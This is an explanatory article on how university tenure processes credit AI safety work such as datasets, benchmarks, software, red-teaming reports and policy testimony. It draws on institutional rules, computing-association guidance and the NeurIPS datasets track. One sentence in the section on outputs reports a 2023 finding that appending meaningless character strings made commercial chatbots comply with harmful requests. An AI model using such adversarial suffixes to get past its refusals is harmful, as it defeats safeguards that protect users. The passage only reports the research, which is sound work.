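# Credit for benchmarks, software, evaluations and policy work in academic tenure dossiers

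## How a tenure case is assembled and judged

Tenure is an academic appointment with no end date. A professor who holds it can ordinarily lose the post only for serious cause. Universities say this protects people whose job is to pursue the truth. Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), an engineering university in Massachusetts, begins its tenure rules, WPI's *Chapter Three*, by stating that scholars need to be shielded from pressure inside and outside the institution. New assistant professors work for several years on probation. Colleagues, outside experts and administrators then use a file called the tenure dossier to decide whether to grant them tenure or let them go.

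Published research has long dominated the tenure file. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, do publish articles, but a good deal of their work takes other forms, such as test sets, software, reports of how a model misbehaved, and evidence to a legislature. Whether such work helps a candidate depends partly on a university's written rules and partly on the people who apply them, most of whom work in other fields.

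### From probation to decision

Probation in North America usually lasts about six years. At WPI, the "tenure clock" runs for five years, and the review takes place in the sixth. A candidate who fails the review gets one more year of employment. The School of Data Science at the University of Virginia keeps much the same calendar. Its *SDS Promotion and Tenure Policy for Tenure-Track, Tenured, and Academic General Faculty* (2020, last revised December 2025) is detailed enough to follow one case from beginning to end.

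Virginia ordinarily caps probation at seven years, with the tenure review in the sixth. A candidate may ask for an earlier review but gets only one attempt at tenure. The dean and provost can add a year for a new child, a severe illness or a heavy public-service duty that cuts into research. A candidate who advises a government could therefore get more time before review, but the provision gives no credit for the advice itself.

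A mid-term review takes place in the third year. The assistant professor submits a CV and roughly six pages of statements, two committees vote, and the dean either renews the appointment for at least three years or gives twelve months' notice. For someone who builds benchmarks or software, this is the first formal chance to learn how senior colleagues regard the work, with time left to write more papers if they are unimpressed.

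The tenure case takes about sixteen months, from January, when the candidate receives instructions, to the provost's decision in May of the following year. The candidate first prepares a dossier, which includes a CV that groups publications by type (journal articles, conference papers, books and so on) and lists datasets and software separately. The suggested length is five to ten pages for the research statement, three to five for teaching and three for service. The candidate also highlights up to five works, which may include software or a dataset.

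The next step is to collect external letters, which are confidential assessments by people outside the university. The candidate proposes at least ten names. Six must be at "arm's length", which rules out advisers, close collaborators and co-workers; the others may be co-authors who can explain what the candidate contributed to joint work. A faculty committee draws up its own list, chooses from both, and aims for six letters, at least three of which must come from arm's-length writers. The referees receive the CV, the statements, the publications and a copy of the school's policy, and write their letters over the summer.

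The first vote follows in early autumn. At most universities the candidate's department votes, but Virginia's data science school has no departments, so a committee of its own senior faculty votes instead. Two or more members study the dossier closely and present it, the committee discusses the case, and those present vote by a show of hands. A second committee, made up of full professors appointed by the dean, then reviews the same file, votes separately, and reports on the strengths and weaknesses of the case, explaining any dissent. If the candidate comes from a discipline with few representatives in data science, such as philosophy, this committee may ask for up to two additional opinions.

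The candidate can read both reports, with names removed, and has ten days to respond. The dean decides whether to agree with the committees and writes to the provost, the university's chief academic officer. The provost takes advice from a university-wide committee. An assistant professor's file goes through every stage of review even if both school committees vote against it.

Other universities arrange the last steps differently. At the University of Texas at Austin, the president makes the final recommendation, according to the university's *2025-26 Promotion & Tenure*. At WPI, tenure requires a positive vote of the trustees. At both, the later readers are likely to know less about the candidate's field than the earlier ones did, and to rely more on the letters and reports already in the file.

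### Research, teaching and service

Reviewers judge a candidate's research, teaching and service, but they do not weigh the three equally. WPI requires both high-quality teaching and high-quality scholarship for tenure, while service is "valued and considered". The University of Virginia requires excellence in research and a commitment to excellence in teaching, but its expectations for service are a fair share of committee work and some leadership in the profession. So even distinguished service cannot make up for a thin research record. An item counted as research can help win the case, while the same item counted as service mostly shows that the candidate is a good colleague.

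The same kind of work can count as scholarship at one school and service at another. WPI lists journal editorships as evidence of scholarship, but Virginia lists editorial work for journals under service. WPI counts membership of national and international panels, the form that much scientific advice to governments takes, as service. Virginia is less clear on advice. Its research criteria allow for policy engagement as one form of what the school calls translation, but its dossier instructions put evidence of translation in the same folder as evidence of service. A candidate who spent a year helping a regulator could reasonably describe the work in the research statement but have to file the evidence with the service documents.

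The candidate first categorizes their work in the CV and statements, but committee members do not have to accept those categories. A member who thinks of testimony as public service will probably still see it that way.

### Boyer's categories and the three-part test

The best-known attempt to loosen these headings is *Scholarship Reconsidered* (1990), by Ernest Boyer, then president of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching. Boyer proposed that universities stop setting teaching against research and broaden the meaning of "scholarship", which he divided into four kinds. Discovery produces new knowledge, and is what most people mean by research. Integration connects and interprets what others have found. Application uses expertise to address practical problems, and the scholarship of teaching concerns how people learn a subject. Boyer conceded that these categories divide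 activities that belong together, but thought the division useful for analysing academic work (quoted in Lund University's *Boyer's Scholarship Reconsidered*).

Under this scheme, a review of the evidence on AI risks could count as integration and help with drafting a safety standard could count as application, so neither would have to pass as discovery. Judging the quality of such work was a problem from early on. Committees knew roughly how to tell a good journal article from a bad one, but had no comparable practice for other kinds of work.

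Lee Shulman, who later led the same foundation, proposed in *Course Anatomy* that any kind of work could count as scholarship if it was public, open to critical review, and accessible for other scholars to exchange and use. WPI's *Chapter 4* (2025) adopts these three criteria in almost the same words, requiring, for example, that work be "amenable to critical appraisal". WPI also splits Boyer's category of application in two, with a separate category of engagement for partnerships with communities, and values all five kinds of scholarship equally.

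WPI's test applies only to promotion from associate to full professor, which comes after tenure. *What Is Valued and Who Is Valued for Promotion*, a conference paper on the reform, also describes the 2017 policy as one for associate professors seeking the full rank. Laurie Leshin, then WPI's president, spoke more loosely of new promotion and tenure criteria in a keynote summarized in the National Academies' *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026). She also credited the change with a rise in promotions. But the tenure criteria for WPI's ordinary professors, which the faculty approved in 1988 and last amended in 2011, do not contain the test, so assistant professors are still judged under the older wording. Its examples of scholarship begin with peer-reviewed publications and do not include software or data, although the list is expressly open-ended.

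Shulman's 1999 version of the test is stricter. In a passage quoted in a Vanderbilt University teaching guide, he wrote that an act becomes scholarship when it becomes public, when one's community reviews it, and when members of that community "begin to use, build upon, and develop" it. WPI requires that others *could* appraise and use the work, while Shulman requires that they have done so. A well-documented benchmark that went online last month passes WPI's test but fails Shulman's. Sample Reality's blog post *When Does Service Become Scholarship?* (2013) adapts Shulman's wording to unconventional work in the digital humanities. On that view, the right heading for a piece of work can change as colleagues take it up.

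### The outputs at issue

A "non-article output" is any product of academic work other than a journal article, conference paper or scholarly book. Seven kinds matter most in AI safety.

A dataset is an organized collection of data that others can reuse. RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020, is a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web, which researchers use to study how readily language models produce abusive text. A benchmark adds a scoring rule to a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare systems. TruthfulQA, from 2021, has 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, and it scores a model on whether its answers avoid them. Both were also described in conference papers, which are conventional entries on a CV. A benchmark is one kind of evaluation, which is any structured test of what an AI system can or will do.

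Research software is code written to do research or to let others do it. One example is nnsight, a library from David Bau's group at Northeastern University that researchers use to inspect and alter a language model's internal activity. A red-teaming report describes a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. In 2023, for example, a group including researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that adding strings of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request could get several commercial chatbots to comply. A technical report is a research document that an institution publishes itself rather than through a journal. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, written under Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, is an example.

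The last two, testimony and advisory roles, are policy work. Testimony is formal evidence given to a legislature or other public body. Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified to a subcommittee of the United States Senate in July 2023. An advisory role is a continuing position advising such a body, like the one Virginia Dignum of Umeå University held on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. All three were by then established professors with no tenure vote ahead of them.

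Open software easily passes the three-part test. Public testimony is open to criticism, but other scholars may find little in it to build on. Private advice to a minister, or a red-teaming report that a company keeps confidential, fails the first condition regardless of quality.

### Five points at which credit can disappear

The first step is classifying the work. Testimony at a hearing listed as public service, or a benchmark that appears only in the CV's separate list of datasets, starts with less weight than a paper, and later readers may never reconsider the classification.

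Committees also use peer review as a stand-in for their own judgement when they do not know a field. The University of Virginia asks candidates for the selectivity, impact or acceptance rate of the conferences that took their papers, and UT Austin supplies a form for summarizing the selectivity of publication venues. A code repository accepts everyone, as in effect does an institute's own website. Candidates therefore have no rejection rate to report for work released there, though its users may have scrutinized it harder than any journal would have.

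Evidence that others use the work could fill that gap, but the candidate has to provide it. Virginia asks for a quantitative measure of impact for datasets and software "where possible", and committee members may examine whatever the candidate submits or cites but may not look for evidence themselves. If a government laboratory runs a candidate's evaluation tool every week but the dossier contains no evidence of this, the voters cannot consider it.

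The fourth difficulty is identifying the candidate's own contribution. Large teams build many benchmarks and software libraries, and even a colleague in the same department cannot tell who designed one and who fixed its documentation. Virginia has candidates describe their contribution to each conference paper in brackets beside its entry, but it gives no such instruction for the list of datasets and software. The explanation therefore has to come from the research statement or from letters by co-authors, who are not at arm's length from the candidate.

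The other readers depend most on the letter writers when the work is unfamiliar. In a small field, it may be hard to find enough experts who have never worked closely with the candidate. Virginia eases this a little by accepting letters from peripheral co-authors of papers with many authors, provided both sides disclose the connection. In its request letter, it also tells referees that the school values software, workflows and preprints, but then asks whether the candidate would receive tenure at their own university. A referee whose department counts only papers may have to answer no.

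## What written promotion rules say

Computer scientists have argued since at least 1994 that universities should not judge them on journal papers alone. Much AI safety work is computing work, and computing's own guidance gives fairly generous credit to benchmarks and software libraries. However, no university has to follow that guidance, and departments that cite it do not always adopt the generous parts.

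### Computing's case for artifacts

Computing researchers use "artifact" to mean something built in the course of research, such as a program, chip, robot or database. The National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994) was an early attempt to advise universities on how to judge people who build artifacts. The chair of the committee behind it asked about 20 computer scientists whether a professor should "get tenure for inventing the mouse". Experimentalists tended to say yes and theoreticians no. The survey was small and informal, but it suggests that builders could meet resistance from colleagues in their own department before a dean from another field saw the dossier.

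The committee sided with the builders, arguing that an artifact is the work itself, while a paper describes it. Referees check a paper before it is published, whereas an artifact has to pass what the committee called a "marketplace" test, in which other researchers decide whether to use it. On this reasoning, developing an artifact that widely changes how other people work is comparable to publishing a paper that has the same impact.

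That comparison helps only if others have already adopted the artifact, and a six-year probation leaves little time for that. The National Research Council observed that others often take longer to adopt a more novel artifact. Turning research software into something strangers could install could easily take one person a year, and answering their questions took more time after that. Users usually thanked the maker in an acknowledgement rather than making them a co-author, and did so less often once a tool was widely used. The committee told universities to expect fewer publications and more distributed software from these candidates. It also favoured two or three years of postdoctoral funding, partly to give artifacts more time to spread.

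In a survey for the study, one assistant professor reported cutting back on experiments to produce more theoretical work, which journals and colleagues would recognize more readily. An associate professor who had just won tenure described intense pressure to do the same. The committee could not tell whether fears that experimental work would hurt a tenure case were justified, and it did not try to document cases of people who lost tenure because they built things.

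*Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* is an August 1999 memo from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments and laboratories across North America. Its authors, three computer scientists, urged promotion committees to count selective conferences as heavily as journals and to judge artifacts directly, not only through the papers about them. For each artifact, they wrote, a committee should establish that the claimed benefits come from the candidate's own idea, and then work out how large the benefits are.

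The authors took their standard from Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina. Brooks pointed out that someone who discovers a fact about nature has contributed something, however small. But anyone can write a new program, so a computer scientist has to show that the new program is better. It might run faster, solve a larger class of problems or do something that no earlier program could. The authors added that the improvement must come from a new idea.

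Popularity alone therefore does not satisfy them. They wrote that developers at companies such as IBM and Microsoft produce valuable and widely downloaded software every day without making an academically significant contribution, because those developers work within known techniques and any skilled person would get similar results. The 1994 committee had made much the same point about device drivers, the programs that let a computer operate its hardware.

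An AI safety benchmark that measures deceptive behaviour in a new way would probably meet Brooks's standard. A package that collects existing tests behind one convenient interface would be less likely to meet it, even if ten times as many researchers used it.

In 2015 the CRA turned to the habit of counting papers. Friedman and Schneider (2015), in *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, drew on interviews with the heads of more than 75 university and industry units. They recommended that tenure committees judge candidates on their three to five most important publications, and allowed "systems and other artifacts" to count among them. This is more practical than a general appeal to value software, because readers will notice a dataset among five selected works but may miss one on the ninth page of a CV. The five highlighted works in a University of Virginia dossier serve the same purpose.

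Friedman and Schneider recognized that selecting a few works disadvantages people who work in large teams. Someone may contribute usefully to a dozen projects without being the driving force behind any of the top five, and they asked committees to be sensitive to such cases. Their advice on hiring is narrower than their advice on tenure, since it refers to a candidate's top one or two publications and does not mention artifacts. Someone who builds artifacts may therefore still need strong papers to get hired.

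### The 2025 guidance divides making from maintaining

The CRA revised its advice in 2025 in two documents by the same eleven authors. The shorter one, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), is for deans, provosts and presidents. It lists open-source software, datasets and benchmarks among the "high-impact mechanisms for reporting and sharing research". The list also includes books and patents, along with law briefs and museum exhibits as examples of what computing researchers produce with people in other fields. A candidate whose dean doubts that a benchmark is research can now cite this advice from the discipline's own association.

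*Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, September 2025) is for the committees and department chairs who prepare and judge cases. It discusses artifacts under research but places much of the work around them under service. This service includes managing open-source code and data repositories, advising governments and non-profit organizations, and working for bodies that set technical standards. The document also describes the repositories as critical infrastructure for reproducing results and for benchmarking, and standards work as a way of disseminating research.

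Suppose an assistant professor publishes a benchmark in her second year, then spends three years correcting faulty questions, adding new models to the results table and helping other groups run the tests. Under the September guidance, building the benchmark is research and most of the later work is service. Yet that upkeep is probably why people still use the benchmark when her case comes up, and their use is her best evidence that the original research mattered. If she replaced the questions with a new method of measurement, she could reasonably claim research credit again, but the guidance does not define when maintenance becomes a new contribution.

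The division between research and service is sensible because the research heading exists to reward new knowledge, and answering users' questions rarely produces any. But service counts for little. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, a review of earlier studies, reports that most university departments in the 1980s wanted excellence in at least one of research, teaching and service. By the 2000s they expected it in all three and put most of the emphasis on research. Amato and colleagues ask committees to recognize repositories and standards work as important, but they do not propose giving service more weight in tenure decisions.

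The September guidance also repeats the 1999 warning about popular software almost word for word. Amato and colleagues caution that a person can write a valuable, widely used program that attracts many downloads without making "any significant intellectual contribution". They similarly describe the quality of a paper's publication venue as a useful but not definitive guide. But they leave out the explanation for the software warning, omitting both Brooks's demand for something better and the comparison to commercial developers. A sceptical committee member can therefore quote the warning without having to say what would answer it.

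The same document offers an answer elsewhere by distinguishing four kinds of scholarly contribution. Engineering contributions make something new possible; empirical ones demonstrate a phenomenon by observation, experiment or data analysis; methodological ones create or bring together good ways of doing research; and theoretical ones offer new insights, models or frameworks. A candidate could present a benchmark as a methodological contribution, and a demonstration that a family of models shares some weakness as an empirical one, which would give a committee more to assess than a download count. The document allows committees to consider downloads, numbers of users, patents and licences, but it warns that such figures mislead easily and favours expert opinion.

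### Who should write the letters

Expert opinion on artifacts comes mostly from external letters, and guidance in computing has consistently recommended a wider range of letter writers than universities allow. The National Research Council thought writers should be chosen for their stature and familiarity with the work. It saw no reason to exclude collaborators, and wanted letters from industry and government to carry the same weight as letters from equally qualified academics.

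In 1999 the Computing Research Association went further and suggested asking collaborators, competitors, industrial colleagues and users whether a candidate's idea really produced the claimed benefits. It admitted that some of them would be biased, but accepted this in order to get first-hand information, and said the committee could correct for the bias by seeking other advice. It said evaluators also had to know the artifact itself, because most artifacts "run" and an evaluator can learn things from operating one that no paper would reveal.

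The 2025 advice goes less far on collaborators and gives more detail on procedure. Amato and colleagues recommend about three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion, because they think rising demands have overburdened the field. They strongly suggest that universities accept at least some letters from researchers in industry and government laboratories. They say departments should send each letter writer a few representative publications and artifacts, along with any data needed to reproduce the results, and should explain the candidate's teaching load and resources. For interdisciplinary candidates, they suggest contribution statements describing what each team member did, and a written account of how the department will apply the standards of the candidate's field.

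This advice fits AI safety well, since the people who know an evaluation tool best may work at an AI company or a government institute, but it fits ordinary tenure procedure less well. At the University of Virginia, the close collaborators whom the 1999 memo wanted to hear from cannot write any of the required arm's-length letters, and the school classes anything they send as a letter of support. The minimum package Virginia promises referees includes publications but not software or data, so a candidate who wants referees to run the code needs to put a link to it where they will see it.

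### What departments have adopted

The Department of Computer Science at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) endorses the CRA's advice but still counts papers. In the department's *Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure Document for the Department of Computer Science* (2019), the faculty call the 1999 memo a "seminal guide" and expect to put a copy in every tenure folder. They mention the impact of shared software as one way computing differs from other fields, but their numerical standards do not include software.

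To earn tenure there, a candidate needs a rating of at least "meritorious" in research, teaching and service, and "excellent" in research or teaching. An "excellent" rating in service does not meet the second requirement.

| Rating in research | Refereed publications | External funding |
|---|---|---|
| Meritorious | 10, at least 2 of them "significant" | $150,000, or one significant grant |
| Excellent | 15, at least 3 of them "significant", and 5 with the candidate or the candidate's student as first author | $300,000, including one significant grant |

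Both ratings also require positive external letters. A publication is "significant" if a sufficiently prominent venue accepted it after review, or if others have cited it at least 30 times. Significant publications beyond the minimum count double, and a very highly cited paper may count as several.

A benchmark can score well under these rules if it comes with a paper. If researchers who use the benchmark cite the paper, one successful project could supply a good part of the total. The formula gives no credit for the data and code themselves, and use of a tool is not counted when people run it without citing anything.

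The 1999 memo criticized departments that count journal publications to see whether they exceed a prescribed threshold. UCCS answers part of that criticism by counting conference papers as well as journal articles, but it keeps the threshold. Meeting the numbers is sufficient for a rating but not strictly necessary. The committee can consider the whole research record, and outside recognition can make up for a minor shortfall. That provision might help a candidate with an important software library and nine papers, but probably not one with the same library and two papers.

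The department is stricter about three kinds of creative work: peer-reviewed video games, computer-generated graphics and films. It counts them in workload and annual evaluations but not towards tenure or promotion, and reserves them for faculty who already have tenure. The rule does not mention benchmarks or research software, but it shows that peer review is not always enough to earn credit towards tenure or promotion.

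Other departments seem to have found the CRA most useful on conferences, too. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* cites the 1999 memo in support of counting all peer-reviewed publications, arguing that a conference such as SIGGRAPH, in computer graphics, has more prestige than an average journal. Florida State University includes a CRA best-practices memo in its computer science evaluation rules, alongside a partial list of the field's journals. Three departments are too few to represent the discipline, but the argument about conferences may be easier to adopt because a department that accepts conference papers can go on counting papers, whereas one that accepts artifacts needs a new way to judge quality.

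The University of Virginia's School of Data Science sets no required number of publications, journal impact factor or grant total. Under its "make your case" model, candidates explain why their work matters in their own field, and reviewers judge the whole record by that field's norms. The school's list of usual evidence of excellent research includes citation or use of a candidate's algorithms, data, software and workflows, and the use of platforms such as GitHub to make research accessible.

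Two other parts of the same research criteria are relevant to AI safety work. Under "openness", the school encourages candidates to deposit data and code in public repositories, make results reproducible, and help develop community standards for sharing and reproducibility. "Translation" includes open-source tools, advisory roles and policy engagement. The CRA, by contrast, would classify standards work and government advice as service.

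Virginia calls openness and translation desirable and valued but does not require either. This protects a theorist who has no software to release. It also leaves the value of a software library uncertain, because no rule sets how much excellent tooling can compensate for a short list of papers. An assistant professor in Colorado Springs can count her publications to see roughly where she stands, but one at Virginia has to persuade her colleagues, and the school expects her research statement to give them a framework for evaluating the work.

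The school's rules are more explicit about software for research-track faculty, who have fixed-term appointments and cannot get tenure. For promotion on that track, Virginia requires reviewers to consider all forms of research activity, and it names programming libraries, software products and curated datasets. For tenure, it lists demonstrated citation or use of such outputs as typical evidence of excellence. A new library with few users would therefore have a clearer claim to consideration on the research track than in a tenure case.

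### How common such rules are

Individual departments provide examples of promotion rules but don't show how common those rules are. In *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019) gathered 864 review, promotion and tenure documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. They took a random sample of institutions, stratified by type, then searched university websites and sent faculty at least 915 emails requesting documents. The collection covers 381 departments and other academic units, including 69 in the physical sciences and mathematics, the group closest to computing.

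The researchers searched the documents for chosen terms and counted a university as mentioning a term if any of its documents contained it. Among universities of each type, 90 to 95% mentioned at least one traditional output, a category covering books, conference proceedings, grants, journal articles, monographs and presentations, but not software or datasets. Terms related to public work were also common, with "community" appearing at 87% of universities and "public" at 75%.

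Alperin and colleagues looked at the fifteen words on either side of "public" and "community" to see whether outreach came under service or research. "Service" occurred near "public" 1,170 times and "research" 668 times. Near "community", "service" occurred 4,184 times and "research" 1,671 times. The counts for "community" are weaker evidence about outreach, because the word often meant the academic community. They therefore read the passages and hand-coded those about engaging the public or a community in scholarship. They found at least one such passage at 64% of universities, sometimes under service and often under research.

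These percentages probably make the rules look more uniform than they are, because one sentence from one department was enough to count a whole university. Some universities supplied dozens of departmental documents, while others supplied none. The choice of departments was not fully systematic, and many of the documents have no date. Because the percentages measure only mentions, they are a reasonable guide to the language of promotion rules, but they cannot show how committees vote or how much credit they will give any particular piece of work.

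Alperin and colleagues quote some rules that show how departments separate research from service. Kalamazoo College accepts public work as scholarship if it flows directly from the professor's expertise and generates new ways of thinking. The geography and geology department at the University of Southern Mississippi can count a document written for a funding agency as applied research if it has been rigorously reviewed and either offers a new approach to a problem or reports the results of a long investigation. Under either rule, a technical study for a regulator would have a fair chance of counting, unlike a routine briefing.

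Other universities have stricter rules. The physical sciences division at the University of Wisconsin–Madison treats public engagement as professional service, which can strengthen a candidate's case but cannot be its basis. At the University of Guelph, similar public work could receive different credit in different departments. Psychology normally evaluates popular books and magazine articles as service to the community, while political science treats research partnerships with communities as scholarship.

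Only 5% of the universities mentioned open access, meaning publication that anyone can read without paying, far fewer than mentioned public engagement. Most mentions of open access were warnings, which Alperin and colleagues attributed to confusion between open-access journals and predatory ones, which take authors' money without proper review. A rule like Virginia's, which encourages candidates to release their work openly, was therefore unusual, at least when the researchers collected the documents in 2016 and 2017.

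Studies of medical and biomedical faculties have found similar results. In *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in biomedical sciences faculties*, Rice, Raffoul and colleagues (2020) randomly sampled 170 universities from an international ranking. Of these, 146 had biomedical faculties, and 92 of those had usable guidelines. The researchers checked the guidelines for five traditional criteria, such as number of publications, and seven non-traditional ones, such as data sharing. *Team science criteria and processes for promotion and tenure*, a later article on health science faculty, reports that an analysis of 92 universities, evidently this one, found more emphasis on the traditional criteria.

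The seven non-traditional criteria in *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in faculties of medicine*, a parallel study of fifteen Canadian research universities, include data sharing, open-access publishing and alternative ways of sharing research, but not software. *Do German university medical centres promote robust and transparent research?* found that the number of publications and the order of authors' names dominated almost all policies on degrees and appointments. Most tenure and appointment policies also rewarded journal impact factors and grant money.

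Medicine has had no equivalent of the CRA's long campaign for artifacts, so its figures may understate what a computer science department would accept. They are more relevant to the later stages of review, when a university-wide committee or a provost reads the file. A biologist on that committee may well come from a department whose written rules reward publications and grants, and will need an explanation of why a benchmark should count alongside them.

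## Datasets and benchmarks as peer-reviewed papers

Since 1994, computing's professional bodies have asked promotion committees to judge artifacts directly, which requires them to learn a new kind of evaluation. Machine learning researchers got credit for datasets and benchmarks more easily by publishing them as papers at a conference that committees already respected. The main venue is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious annual meetings in the field. In 2021 it opened a separate Datasets and Benchmarks track with its own reviewers and rules.

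### An old incentive for neglected work

In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, the track's founders, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), attributed the neglect of data work to how papers got accepted. A record score on one of a few well-known datasets helped a paper on a new algorithm get into the conference, so researchers kept using convenient data, even toy problems and data with known biases. Tests on less familiar but more realistic data were harder to publish, and the field valued them less. Vanschoren and Yeung took their premise that good models need good data from a 2021 article by Sambasivan and colleagues.

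Vanschoren's later slides, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, give the count behind this complaint. Only 4 of 1,903 accepted papers introduced new datasets and 10 introduced benchmarks, together 0.7% of the total. He dates the count to 2021, but it almost certainly describes the 2020 conference, for which the news site Synced (2020) reported 1,903 acceptances. The organizers' NeurIPS fact sheet later gave a final figure of 1,898 for 2020, and Synced (2021) reported 2,344 for 2021.

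The count covers papers that focused on a dataset or benchmark, so it probably misses algorithm papers that also released data. It also doesn't measure how many dataset papers reviewers had rejected. Vanschoren claims that the ordinary reviewing rules alone had caused most of the good work to be rejected, but he gives no figures.

The response to the new track suggests that he was at least partly right. The founders announced it in April 2021, with deadlines in June and August. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, Vanschoren and Yeung reported 484 submissions and 174 acceptances over the two rounds. They estimated that 55% of the accepted papers introduced datasets, 20% benchmarks and 25% both. Few groups can build a dataset from scratch in four months, so much of this work must already have been finished or under way.

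Vanschoren also considered new incentives such as altmetrics, which measure attention through downloads, online mentions and the like, but judged them difficult. He preferred what he called "new (old) incentives: NeurIPS papers!" These help tenure candidates because no department has to change its rules. Even a department that counts papers, like the one in Colorado Springs, would accept one from the track as a refereed publication. However, the credit goes to the paper rather than to the artifact.

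### Separate rules and an equal bar

Machine learning conferences usually review papers double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. Datasets often sit on websites that name their makers, so the founders required single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are. Authors also had to explain how they had collected the data, what it contained, how others should use it responsibly and how they would keep it available. Vanschoren and Yeung made authors responsible for maintaining their datasets after publication and for any violations of other people's rights in the data.

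From the start, NeurIPS told authors that reviewing in the track would be "equally stringent" but designed for a different kind of work. Vanschoren insisted that datasets and benchmarks could not be second-class papers. He found this hardest to achieve because the track's reviewers had less experience.

Acceptance rates allow a rough comparison of the two tracks. The 2021 main-track rate comes from Synced, and the other figures come from the organizers.

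| Year | Track submissions | Track acceptances | Track acceptance rate | Main-track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 26% |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | – |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |

The 2023 NeurIPS fact sheet gives 487 submissions for 2022. The table instead uses the 447 that NeurIPS announced in 2022, which fits the acceptance rate published with it. The 2024 total of 460 papers comes from NeurIPS's own paper list.

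In its first three years, the track accepted about a third of submissions, while the main track accepted about a quarter in the years with figures for both. The University of Virginia asks candidates to report the selectivity of their conferences, and a reader who sees 36% beside 26% may conclude that the track had lower standards, although acceptance rates also depend on who submits. Since 2024 the two rates have been nearly equal.

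The organizers deliberately brought the tracks together. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) describes recruiting reviewers jointly and using a shared procedure to settle disagreements. Submissions rose again that year, to 1,995. The chairs also found that reviewers' scores tended to be higher and closer together than in the main track. A dataset is seldom wrong in the way a proof or an algorithm can be, and reviewers have to decide whether a test for a small specialty is worth as much as one for a popular problem.

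To separate papers with similar scores, the chairs asked senior area chairs, who supervise the review of a large group of papers, to rank the submissions in their group. The senior area chairs also had to write a justification for any paper ranked below the track's average score of 4.25. This gives some protection to a benchmark for an uncommon safety problem, because a senior researcher can argue for it when its scores don't stand out. Acceptance therefore rests partly on a comparative judgement of importance, much like the one a tenure committee makes.

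### What the track accepts now

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets" and widened its scope. NeurIPS defines evaluation as "processes, practices, tools, and resources for making evaluative claims about AI/ML systems". Its examples include auditing and red-teaming methods, simulators, user studies and metrics. Researchers can still submit benchmarks, as one form of evaluation, and new datasets if they explain what claims the data can support.

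The 2026 NeurIPS call for papers also invites negative results and attempts to reproduce or stress-test earlier evaluations. A submission does not have to introduce a model or beat an existing score. An AI safety researcher who shows that a popular honesty test measures general knowledge instead would have a publishable result under this call, even without building a replacement.

Reviewers apply NeurIPS's usual criteria of quality, clarity, significance and originality, and the conference explains what these mean for each type of contribution. For a benchmark, reviewers ask whether another team could run it from the paper and whether it changes how the field measures progress. An evaluation tool should be robust, have documentation that lets strangers install it, and go meaningfully beyond existing tools. A dataset offered as an end in itself does not meet the criteria.

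These instructions could help in a tenure case because they give a committee a leading conference's written standard for judging unconventional work. The standard for tools resembles Brooks's but also counts a new workflow as original, so a package of existing safety tests might pass if it made the tests more reliable.

The conference has also tightened its practical requirements. Authors must make new data available when they submit, normally through an established hosting site, and describe it in Croissant, a machine-readable format. If the main contribution is a reusable benchmark suite or software tool, they must also submit working code. When hosting became compulsory in 2025, *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, by Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, explained that reviewers without common standards were inconsistent and could overlook valuable work. For 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements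 for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, by Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, added a requirement to report a dataset's limitations, possible biases and intended use.

Together, these duties bring a paper's data and code close to passing WPI's three-part test. To pass Shulman's stricter version, they still need evidence of use after publication.

Reviewing in the track is now double-blind by default. In 2025 NeurIPS let authors choose, but the 2026 call reserves single-blind review for datasets that authors cannot properly anonymize. Under the call, benchmarks that extend existing public code need only a best effort at anonymization, whereas the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines require double-blind review for all benchmark papers. A group that builds on its own well-known safety toolkit may struggle to anonymize its paper. For a little-known assistant professor, anonymity should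 make acceptance more convincing, since nobody can attribute it to a famous co-author.

Widening the track also changes who publishes there. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to choose a track by their main contribution and frame the paper to match, and does not let them switch later. One of its examples is *Fairness Through Awareness*, a largely theoretical 2011 paper that defined a way to measure whether an algorithm treats similar people alike. The organizers would now place it in Evaluations and Datasets because its main contribution is a metric. If a committee regards the track as second best, that now disadvantages theorists of measurement as well as people who collect data.

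### Whether committees treat the papers as equal

There seems to be no published study of how tenure committees weigh papers from this track against main-track papers. The available evidence is about what a committee will see in the file.

Formally, papers from the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track are now hard to tell apart from main-track papers. According to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*, the track's 2021 papers have separate proceedings, while papers from 2022 onwards appear in the main NeurIPS proceedings. The track also had a separate best-paper category in 2021, as Synced reported, but by 2025 NeurIPS listed one of its papers among the four best of the whole conference.

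At least one university presents datasets and benchmarks papers as ordinary successes at a top conference. The University of Mannheim's *Two Papers accepted for NeuRIPS 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* cites the conference's A* rank, the top grade in a widely used ranking of computing venues, and an acceptance rate of 25%. (The page places the conference in Vancouver, the 2024 location, so the year it gives is probably wrong.) The page is publicity, though, and a department may value such papers less when it votes on tenure.

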